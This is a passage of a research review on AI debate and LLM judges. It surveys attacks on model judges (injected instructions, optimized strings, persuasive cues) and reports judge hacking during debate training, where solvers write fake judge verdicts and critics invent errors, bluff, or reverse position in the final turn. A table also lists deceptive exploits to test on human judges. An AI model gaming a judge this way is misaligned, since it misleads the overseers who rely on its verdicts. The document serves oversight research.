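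The task mattered more. When judges compared two answers, attacks succeeded about 70% of the time on text summaries but only 28% to 31% on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. This suggests that judges may be easier to attack in debates about questions where correctness is hard to check. The success rate also varied by judge, from 7% to 60% on mathematics alone.

The gradient-based attacks did poorly in the main comparison, where on average they lowered scores relative to the quality of the answers. But Li and colleagues ran some of these searches on one model and then tested the text on another, so the result is mostly evidence that the attacks transfer poorly between models. White-box attacks can work much better on the model they target. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an attack called JudgeDeceiver succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on four open-weight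 judges, while the best handwritten attack reached about 40%.

No defence worked well without also harming the judging of honest answers. The most protective one split the text into different units before the judge read it, which disrupts strings that depend on the usual units. In the translation tests, it cut the success rate from about 60% to 17%, but it also badly distorted the judge's scores for honest answers. Asking another language model to detect attacks cut the rate to 27%, but the detector rejected a third of honest answers. Marking where the submitted text began and ended, or warning the judge about manipulation, made no clear difference.

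Rewriting the judge's instructions helped more in some cases. For one small judge, Mistral-7B, different instructions reduced the success rate of one attack from 96% to 14%. Results for a model judge therefore depend partly on the instructions it received.

### Attacks on the model and attacks on the reader

A model-only attack exploits how a model processes text. It may be an odd string, or an instruction that the model obeys even though it came from a debater. A readable attack works through its meaning, for example by making a false claim, citing an expert's supposed approval or complimenting the judge.

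One way to test whether an attack is readable is to reword it and address it to a person. It passes if it still makes sense as an attempt to persuade them. An odd string fails because it has no message to reword. An order to award full marks is easy to reword, but it fails because a person has no reason to obey it.

How an attacker found a text does not determine whether it is model-only. Several of the fixed tricks that Li and colleagues assessed were model-only, though none needed a gradient. An attacker with white-box access can also push the search toward fluent text by adding a penalty for improbable wording to the loss.

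Even a fluent attack may work only on models. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that words to which the judge model assigns high probability can reverse its yes-or-no verdict. A filter that removes improbable text would catch most gradient-built strings but could miss these words. If the words contain no argument, they give a person no more reason to change a verdict than gibberish does.

Length is harder to classify. Li and colleagues tested a commercial judge from Alibaba Cloud by adding varying amounts of irrelevant text to one flawed answer. The answer's overall score moved between about 4 and 8 out of 10 and did not rise steadily with length. A person might tire of the padding but would have little reason to vary their scores that way, so this looks like a model-only effect, although the evidence comes from a single answer.

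A longer explanation, by contrast, may seem more thorough to a person as well. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, tested readable changes of style, including length, with an algorithm that learned from a judge's scores which of eight kinds of edit to try next. More than 65% of attacks raised the score, typically by one or two points on a nine-point scale. All five judges gave higher scores to longer answers and more italics, but the effects of other features varied. Special characters, for example, raised scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 but lowered them from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Texts optimized for one judge usually failed on another, which suggests that even readable attacks can depend on a particular model's biases.

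A false claim to have checked the work is readable, since a dishonest expert could make the same claim to a person. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added seven kinds of favourable cue to answers without changing the answers' content. Only a note that the answer had been carefully revised clearly raised scores, from an average of 5.8 to 6.6 out of 10 for Llama-3.1-8B. A note that most reviewers had liked the answer lowered the average to 5.4.

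Xu and colleagues also asked graduate students in computer science to compare answers with and without notes about revision, reviewers' opinions, citations or the author's identity. The students rated the two versions as practically equal. Xu and colleagues used this comparison mainly to explain why unfavourable notes lowered the models' scores. The students also saw both versions together, and a person who saw only the version with a false assurance might trust it more.

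Claims about what happened can have a much larger effect than general assurances. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), judges assessed AI agents carrying out tasks on websites. Rewriting the agents' stated reasoning while leaving their actions unchanged raised the rate at which judges wrongly accepted failed attempts by up to 90%. Invented signs of progress worked better than changes of style. A person could believe these lies too, although either a human or a model judge could catch them by comparing the claims with the record of actions.

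### Persuasive sentences in wrong mathematics solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested readable cues in mathematics grading, where they should have no effect. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics collections and had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors. Fourteen model judges scored these from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence. The main results cover four of the judges, or 24 combinations of judge and collection for each cue.

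| Cue | What the sentence appeals to | Score rose, out of 24 | Average change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge's earlier ratings of similar work | 22 | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The effort made to help the judge | 23 | +2.2% |
| Identity | The judge's nature as a logical model | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert's approval | 18 | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge's insight | 16 | +0.4% |
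| Majority | Widespread agreement | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity | The author's limitations and hard work | 7 | −1.0% |

The last column includes the combinations in which the score fell. Hwang and colleagues averaged only the increases, which gives 3.6% for consistency and 0.9% for pity, so even pity looks mildly effective.

The effects were small. A 3.2% rise turns a score of 3.5 into about 3.6. Pairs of cues had larger effects, raising some scores by about 10%. The cues often had the opposite effect on GPT-4o. Its score rose in only 14 of 42 combinations of cue and collection, and an appeal to majority opinion lowered it on all six collections. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

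Such small changes matter most when the judge is nearly undecided. In another test, Qwen 2.5 14B compared 100 pairs of solutions. Adding the consistency cue to one side raised that side's share of wins from 36% to 42%. Most of the gain came from ties, which fell from 23% to 17.5%, while the other side's share barely changed. Telling this judge to ignore persuasion weakened some cues but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to strengthen the cues.

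All the scored solutions were wrong, so the experiment does not show that persuasion favours the wrong side of a debate. The same sentences might have helped correct solutions just as much. The sentences were also handwritten, with no search for the best wording, so the results give little evidence of how strongly optimized sentences could sway a judge.

Several of these cues would also change if the judge were a person. The consistency cue refers to earlier ratings, and a person can often remember whether they gave them, while a model with no memory of earlier sessions can't check. The identity cue is addressed to a model, so it would need rewriting, perhaps as a compliment to a careful mathematician. That would be a new attack, and success on models would be weak evidence of how it works on people. The reciprocity and authority cues need no such changes.

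Only readable attacks could fool people by persuasion. Before paying human judges, a researcher can discard odd strings, instructions to the model and irrelevant padding, even if they worked well in the search. False claims of checking, expert approval and fuller explanations are worth testing on people because a person could believe them.

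## Training debaters against a model judge

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes the debater itself, so a trick that is rewarded on one question can carry over to all the others. In one large experiment, training a critic alongside the solver kept a fixed judge accurate for much longer, but in another, the critic learned to fool the judge.

### How a reward becomes a habit

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and the judge scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the average score and adjusts the model's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely:

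change in weights ∝ Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ | q)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer yᵢ, r̄ is the average reward, and π(yᵢ | q) is the probability that the model writes yᵢ in reply to question q.

Suppose the model writes eight wrong answers. The judge gives 0.25 to six of them and 0.75 to the two that claim to have checked the result. The average is 0.375, so the two with the claim score 0.375 above average and the other six score 0.125 below. The update makes the model more likely to claim it has checked its result, but can't teach it the right answer, because none of the eight contains it. Since the same weights answer every question, the claim may spread to other questions too.

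These gains also compound. If a habit appears in 0.1% of answers, best-of-16 can raise that to at most 1.6%, but training that doubled the habit's odds in each of ten rounds would raise it to about half of all answers.

Training also gives rare habits more chances to appear. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), models wrote 64 answers at each training step. Over 150 steps, a habit found in one of every thousand answers would appear about ten times, even if training never made it more common.

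Kenton and colleagues found a sign that the judge's errors carry over between questions more easily than mathematical skill does. They repeated their training on a fifth of the problems, once with a judge's verdicts as the reward and once with an answer key. Training with the key led to much better performance on the training problems than on unseen ones, while the gap was much smaller after training with the judge. They suggest that a judge's errors may be similar on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the debater a habit that it uses on all questions.

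### Training with and without a critic

In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model judged a stronger one.

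The team compared four kinds of training:

- a solver alone, where the judge reads only the solution;
- a solver and a critic, where the judge also reads a short critique;
- a solver and a critic with a rebuttal, where the solver answers the critique before the judge decides;
- a solver rewarded by the answer key, as an approximate upper limit on what the judge's verdicts could achieve.

The algorithm trained a turn by keeping the earlier turns fixed, sampling several versions of that turn and playing each debate to its end. Differences in reward then reflected that turn more than the earlier ones.

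Kenton and colleagues measured the quality of the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct and FP incorrect solutions, and rejects TN incorrect and FN correct ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect judging and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Accuracy can make a useless judge look good when most solutions are correct. For example, if 80 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 90% of the incorrect ones, it is right 74% of the time but its MCC is 0.

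When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and the solver's accuracy fell, a clear case of judge hacking. When it trained with a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, solver alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, solver and critic | 74.7% |
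| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. That share is uncertain because the team ran the answer-key training only once, compared with three runs of the solver alone and four of debate. The team also warns that its statistics overstate the certainty of the ranking. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point difference at the peak, because without an answer key nobody can see when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

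The critic may not be the only reason for this stability. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that changes more slowly would also take longer to find the judge's errors. But in early tests, a critic that did not train alongside the solver gave no better results than no critic at all. Selecting stronger critiques had also helped little in Arcadia Alignment's tree search, so training may help in a way that selection can't, perhaps because the critic adapts as the solver changes.

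### What the solver and the critic learned

The solver that was trained alone began to insert comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary opponent. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. It also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

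One published example is a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders of typing after lunch. The solver assumes that letter 9 arrives after lunch and is typed first, then counts the possible sets of letters left from the first seven, which gives 2⁷ = 128. The solver then describes an imaginary opponent who finds no flaws and an imaginary judge who agrees, and repeats that the answer is correct. The real judge accepted the solution.

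The solver mishandled letter 9. If letters 2 and 5 are left, the secretary must type 5 before 2, but letter 9 can come before, between or after them, or may already be finished. The solver counted only one of these four possible orders. Counting every case this way gives 704.

In debate, the solver stopped writing these imaginary verdicts, although it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to object to ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real, which won it a few votes but seldom a majority. The critic often conceded that a solution was correct early in training, but rarely did so by the end.

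The critic's instructions made little difference. One version told it to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, while another asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. Training produced the same combative critic with both, because the critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution.

The critic could also win by writing more. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for long answers. Their word limits, with a penalty for any excess, stopped the critic from winning so consistently. At the longest limit, 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text, and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable. A short limit, however, may leave the critic too little space to explain a subtle error.

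Kenton and colleagues concluded that judge hacking is "probably the default result" of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. The judge's instructions already told it to ignore persuasive language and treat the critique with suspicion, so such a warning was not enough to prevent judge hacking.

Another test kept the solver fixed and used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly, although a similar critic trained to classify the solutions itself did reasonably well. At least part of the difficulty was therefore in convincing the judge, whose verdicts may have changed too little or too unpredictably for the critic to learn from them.

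### A weaker judge and a bluffing critic

To test a less capable judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off Flash Lite's private reasoning and limited its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. The solver trained alone hacked this judge even faster. A critique slowed the decline, and a rebuttal slowed it further, although a rebuttal had brought no advantage with the normal judge. Solver accuracy with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was almost the same as with the normal judge and only a critique.

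The debates became less honest. The critic made up quotations from the solver and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters, and this easily swayed the weakened judge. When the solver could reply, it also used capital letters and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. Allowing a rebuttal can therefore improve the verdicts even when both debaters are learning to mislead the judge.

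The team also instructed some players to mislead the judge. A solver told to give wrong answers began with low accuracy, but training soon overrode the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. Apparently it was easier to win by solving the problem than by hiding a mistake. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic.

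### How solutions can improve while the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent experiment that found this pattern without instructing any debater to mislead. It used MATH, a collection of competition problems, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the debater and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. A proposer wrote a solution and a critic attacked it. In a longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic responded last. Each training step used 512 debates, so a run of 100 steps needed about as many verdicts as Arcadia Alignment's tree search used on a single question. It cost about $250.

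The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than training the proposer alone and worse than training with an answer key. But after about 50 training steps with the longer debate, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, general terms, for instance by calling it incomplete or insufficient as a proof, without identifying a real flaw. In the longer debates it also learned to agree with the solution at first and then call it incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. A judge as capable as the debaters showed the same trend, but more slowly and less severely.

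The proposer could still improve because its training depends on differences between scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge gives correct solutions 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.4, and that harsh critiques lower these averages to 0.4 and 0.1. If a score above 0.5 counts as acceptance, the judge now rejects both kinds. But the training algorithm subtracts the average score, and with equal numbers of each kind, correct solutions still score 0.15 above it and wrong ones 0.15 below. The proposer therefore keeps learning, even though the judge's verdicts no longer separate correct solutions from wrong ones.

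This works only as long as the judge's scores still differ between solutions. If the critic persuaded the judge to give every solution the same score, the proposer would learn nothing. A developer who wanted to use the debate itself to check an answer would have a problem much earlier, because the judge would already be rejecting correct solutions.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why one critic protected the judge and the other misled it:

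- The MATH problems were easy for the debater, so the team limited each piece of writing to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words, to make them harder. Google DeepMind's problems left both the solver and the critic more to learn.
- The critic in the MATH experiment could write several times as much as the critic with a 150-word limit, and in the longer version it spoke last.
- The judges differed in ability. Flash Lite reasoned at length and could solve two thirds of the problems it judged.
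- The main measures also differ. One experiment emphasised the judge's accuracy and the other the proposer's, and these can move in opposite directions.

In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, a critic without a word limit also beat that judge, which suggests that the results differ less than they seem to. But a word limit can't be the whole explanation, since the bluffing critic fooled the weakened judge in a few words. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. The MATH results also come from a single random seed, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the proposer alone.

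### Stronger judges and panels of judges

If judge hacking comes from a weak judge, a better judge might prevent it. Wang tested this by training two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges of different sizes and families. The trained models solved school word problems from the GSM8K collection. There was no critic, and the judge answered yes or no without seeing the correct answer or writing out any reasoning.

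Wang measured how far training had increased the judge's acceptance of wrong answers with the fraction

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and F₀ is that share at the start. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table gives h late in training for the smaller model. It also gives each judge's initial AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

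| Judge | Initial AUC | h late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Within each model family, training the debaters fooled the larger judge less. But judges of similar size from different families varied widely. Even the best judge accepted 47% of the smaller model's wrong answers by the end of training, up from 16%.

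Wang also asked whether the judge's own ability matters more than its advantage over the model in training. The 0.5-billion model trained against a judge about six times its size and reached h = 0.5 after about 26 steps. The 1.5-billion model trained against a judge about five times its size and took about 90 steps. The first judge had the larger advantage but was weaker in absolute terms, so the faster rise to h = 0.5 against it suggests that the judge's own ability matters more. With only twelve combinations of model and judge, though, Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically. The experiment also provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the debater, because the only judge smaller than its model solved the problems about as well as the model did.

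None of the judges' rewards clearly improved accuracy on unseen problems. Training with an answer key instead raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge was the reason that model had not clearly improved. The smaller model did not clearly improve with the answer key either.

Zhou studied what happens when the judge changes after training. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers, and then trained to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou made the model answer without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval barely changed and accuracy rose slightly.

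Low accuracy leaves room for this kind of failure. If a is the share of correct answers, F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and M the share of correct answers it rejects, then

approval rate − accuracy = (1 − a)F − aM ≤ 1 − a

When the model got 21% of questions right, the gap between the judge's approval and the model's accuracy could have reached 79 percentage points, and Zhou observed 73.5. When the model could reason and got 84% right, the gap was 8.6 points. A judge's approval can therefore be most misleading on the hardest questions, where debate would be most useful.

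Judges that took no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers after it. In one run, the share accepted rose from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B, from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B. A panel that approved an answer only if judges from three model families all agreed still accepted 65% of wrong answers after training, up from 44%, averaged over three runs.

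A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest, or 50% of wrong answers overall. All three would accept about 36% of wrong answers, because plausible answers fool them all, compared with 12.5% if their mistakes were unrelated. If training made every wrong answer look plausible, the figure would rise to 73%. When Zhou trained directly against a panel, its acceptance of wrong answers similarly rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge that wasn't used in training was also fooled more often.

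Changing the judge's procedure worked much better. A judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer cut this to 1.2%. When Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the candidate answer and used the result as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, this judge could solve 93% of the problems. Zhou's programming test showed that the method doesn't help a judge whose own solutions are mostly wrong.

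Wang found less transfer between judges. Answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, while answers that fooled the two larger Qwen judges fooled it more often. If that pattern holds more widely, researchers looking for arguments that work on many judges should train against a strong one.

Having an opponent may also affect how well arguments transfer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters and consultants to argue about short stories that the judge could see only through quotations. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training the consultants had no clear effect.

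Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to a different model, GPT-4o, which had not been trained on those verdicts. As the debaters improved, their win rates with the two judges rose together, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for consultants. The debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the stories, while the consultants began repeating the same quotations. Some of the consultants' success therefore seems to have depended on one judge's peculiarities.

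The judge was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of cases when it read two separate consultancies side by side, so the debaters' replies to each other may have mattered little. Seeing both cases together seems to have helped the judge more than the replies did.

### Exploits to try on people

Most of these habits count as readable attacks under the earlier test, because a dishonest person could use them on another person. The exception is the solver's imitation of the judge's voice, which a person would probably find strange.

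| Exploit | Where it appeared | What to show a human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent solution with one mistake | Wang; Zhou | The solution, unchanged |
| Invented error or quotation | Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | A specific false criticism of a correct solution |
| Harsh criticism with no specific flaw | The MATH experiment | A confident dismissal of a correct solution |
| Agreement, then a late reversal | The MATH experiment | A debate in which the critic changes sides in the last turn |
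| Complaint about ambiguous wording | Kenton and colleagues | An objection that doesn't affect the answer |
| Very long critique | Kenton and colleagues, before word limits | Long and short versions of the same criticism |

The first row is the hardest to distinguish from an ordinary mistake. Wang published one solution in which three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures and the total is given as 31 instead of 41. Every earlier step is right, and the seven-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Among 220 answers of this kind, the most common first error was a wrong plan for solving the problem, and the second most common was an arithmetic slip. In most runs, the answers that fooled the judge were shorter than the wrong answers it rejected, so length did not explain their success.

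Training also supplies the unoptimized arguments that these tests need for comparison. A researcher can have versions of the same debater from the beginning and end of a run argue the same side of the same question. The published transcripts from the MATH experiment cover 20 questions at six points in training, so some of these pairs already exist.

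## How closely model judges match human judges

Whether these exploits would fool people depends partly on how similar model and human verdicts are. In published comparisons, model judges are often about as accurate as people but still disagree with them about many individual debates. Few of these comparisons use text optimized against a judge, which is where a model standing in for human judges most needs to agree with them.

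### Three kinds of match

A model judge can match human judges by being right as often as they are, by giving the same verdicts on the same transcripts, or by giving the same verdicts on transcripts that an attacker has optimized.

Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the verdicts agree. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If they never make a mistake on the same question, they disagree on 40% of questions and agree on 60%. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on 68%. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on everything. In general, if h and m are the two accuracies and c is the share of questions that both get wrong,

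agreement = h + m − 1 + 2c

A researcher who wants to know whether the model shares people's mistakes needs c, and the two accuracies reveal little about it.

Attackers make the problem worse by keeping the debates in which the model picks the false side, rather than a random sample. A person agrees with the model on these debates only by being wrong too.

| Errors of two judges who are each 80% accurate | Agreement on all questions | Agreement where the model is wrong |
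|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 60% | 0% |
| Independent | 68% | 20% |
| Always coincide | 100% | 100% |

The last column still describes ordinary debates, and only a test on optimized transcripts can measure the third kind of match.

Many studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by giving their usual mix of answers at random. If both judges in the example say "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and the pair with independent errors has a kappa of 0.36. Two judges can therefore have a kappa well above zero because both are usually right, even if their errors are independent.

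### The early case for model judges

Bowman (2023) wrote that model judges were likely "a good proxy for humans during training". The statement is on a slide from *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at Anthropic and New York University, in which Bowman described training debaters against a model judge.

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes the experiment behind this claim, which Ansh Radhakrishnan led. Two copies of Claude 2, then Anthropic's main model, each wrote one long argument about a story without seeing the other's. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, saw the arguments and the quotations in them but not the story. Each debater's reward depended on the judge's confidence in its answer, and the judge learned from the correct answers.

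Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 unseen questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters gained about 100 Elo points, equivalent to beating their untrained versions 64% of the time. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the debater had written them, and thought the arguments generally improved with training. A commenter asked whether the debaters had started to fool the judge with text that people couldn't understand, and was told they hadn't.

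This was reasonable evidence that the debates stayed readable, but it didn't test whether people would reach the same verdicts, because no human judged the debates. The update listed human judges as a next step. In early runs, before the judge was also trained, the debaters found a phrase that worked on it. They would begin the case for a wrong answer by admitting that the right one looked correct "at first glance". Training the judge solved the problem, but nobody checked whether the phrase would have worked on people.

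Training a judge on correct answers also makes it more accurate, which may make it less like an untrained person. Bowman planned to train the human judges with feedback too. In a separate study that Bowman described, people judged debates between human debaters about similar stories. They reached 84% accuracy after months of practice, but still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. Bowman asked whether human judges have blind spots that no amount of training would remove.

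Khan and colleagues found that human judges were more accurate than model judges under every protocol they tried, but that both did better with debate than with consultancy. A model judge can therefore be useful for comparing protocols even if its accuracy differs from that of people.

### Equal accuracy on the same claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and agreement. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued both sides of each claim over three rounds, using scientific sources. In 448 debates, the human judges were right 70.1% of the time. When GPT-4o judged, it was right 69.8% of the time.

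Model judges and human judges had nearly identical average accuracy, but GPT-4o agreed with people on only 67.9% of claims when both judged the same claims under the same protocol.

If the two accuracies apply to the same debates, the earlier formula implies that the model and the human judges were both wrong in about 14% of them. With independent errors, both would have been wrong in 9% and they would have agreed on 58%, so their mistakes overlapped more than chance would explain. People were wrong in 30% of debates overall and about 46% of those the model got wrong, so they still judged most of the latter correctly.

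### How often people agree with each other

A second person might not have done better than 67.9% agreement, because people often disagree about which arguments are persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people asked to pick the more persuasive of two arguments made the same choice 56% of the time. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs of legal arguments, or 56%.

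The model judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the human majority's choice 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority's choice is steadier than one person's and so easier to match. If each person picks the more popular argument with the same probability p, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.56 when p is about 0.67. A typical person would then match a large majority about 67% of the time, slightly less often than the model did.

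The legal study also shows that overall agreement can hide differences between human and model judges. Both the graduates and the models rated GPT-5.1's arguments the most persuasive, but the models seemed to respond to some features that the graduates didn't find important. An attacker's search for arguments that persuade the models would favor those features, whether or not they affect people.

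On some other tasks, people agree with each other much more and models can match them well. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 model judges with human annotators whose average pairwise kappa was 0.80. The scores of 36 models correlated strongly with the human scores, but only 27 of these also passed a test of item-by-item agreement that used the agreement among humans as its benchmark.

*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) is closer to the task of a debate judge, since it had models and people rate debate speeches. Some models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, but the strong models gave lower scores than people did. This severity doesn't matter much for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, but it matters more when researchers count how many arguments fool the judge, because a strict model may reject an argument that people would accept.

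### When debate helps people more than models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, compares how much people and models learn from a debate. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research.

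Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The project collected 507 human decisions across five conditions, some of which involved groups. The table covers judges who worked alone, and its models had no instructions about what to believe. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the debate had no effect.

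| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | under .01 |

The human percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. Human accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% before consultancy to 48.8% after it.

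The different starting points make these changes hard to compare. People began below the 50% they would get by guessing, while most of the models could already answer the questions correctly. GPT-5.2 gained 5.6 of a possible 15.2 points (37%), a larger share than the 16.3 of 58.7 points (28%) that people gained. Limited room for improvement does less to explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma-3-4B got worse, although Claude Sonnet 4's fall could be due to chance.

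Carro and colleagues tried to give the models a more human starting point by instructing half of them to hold the true general belief and half the false one. This lowered the initial accuracy of the five larger models to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised accuracy by 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 points for GPT-4o, and changed it by less than 2 points for the other three.

But a model told to believe something may not behave like a person who actually believes it. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time when assigned the true belief and 13% of the time when assigned the false one. After it, the figures were 93% and 8%. The model had instructions both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave it good reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how each model handled that conflict.

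The facts in these debates were probably in the models' training data, which would explain their high initial scores. This limits what the experiment can show about questions that neither people nor models can answer alone. Carro and colleagues also note that debates over assigned statements test average performance, not the worst case.

### Which arguments change people's minds

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) studied individual arguments from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change their view. They paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models then played the original poster and decided, one reply at a time, whether it would change their view.

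Agreement was only slightly better than chance, with kappas from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement was 50%, and these kappas mean the models matched the posters on about 54% to 59% of replies. The study didn't have a second group of people judge the same replies. People often disagree about what is persuasive, so other readers might not have predicted the posters' reactions much better.

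The models agreed with each other more than with the human labels, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.55. They may share a way of judging that people don't, but noise in the human labels would produce the same pattern. Each label comes from one person on one occasion, and a reply counted as unsuccessful if it changed the poster's mind only after further discussion.

The features that predicted success are better evidence of a real difference. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means a feature went with more persuasion, and one below 1 means it went with less. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

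| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46* | 1.36* |
| Reply includes a link | 1.16* | 1.11* |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15* | 0.91* |
| Reply uses definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07* | 1.01 |
| Reply uses lists or similar formatting | 1.06 | 1.05* |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90* |
| Post is longer | 0.95* | 0.83* |
| Post uses "I" and "my" more often | 0.99 | 1.16* |

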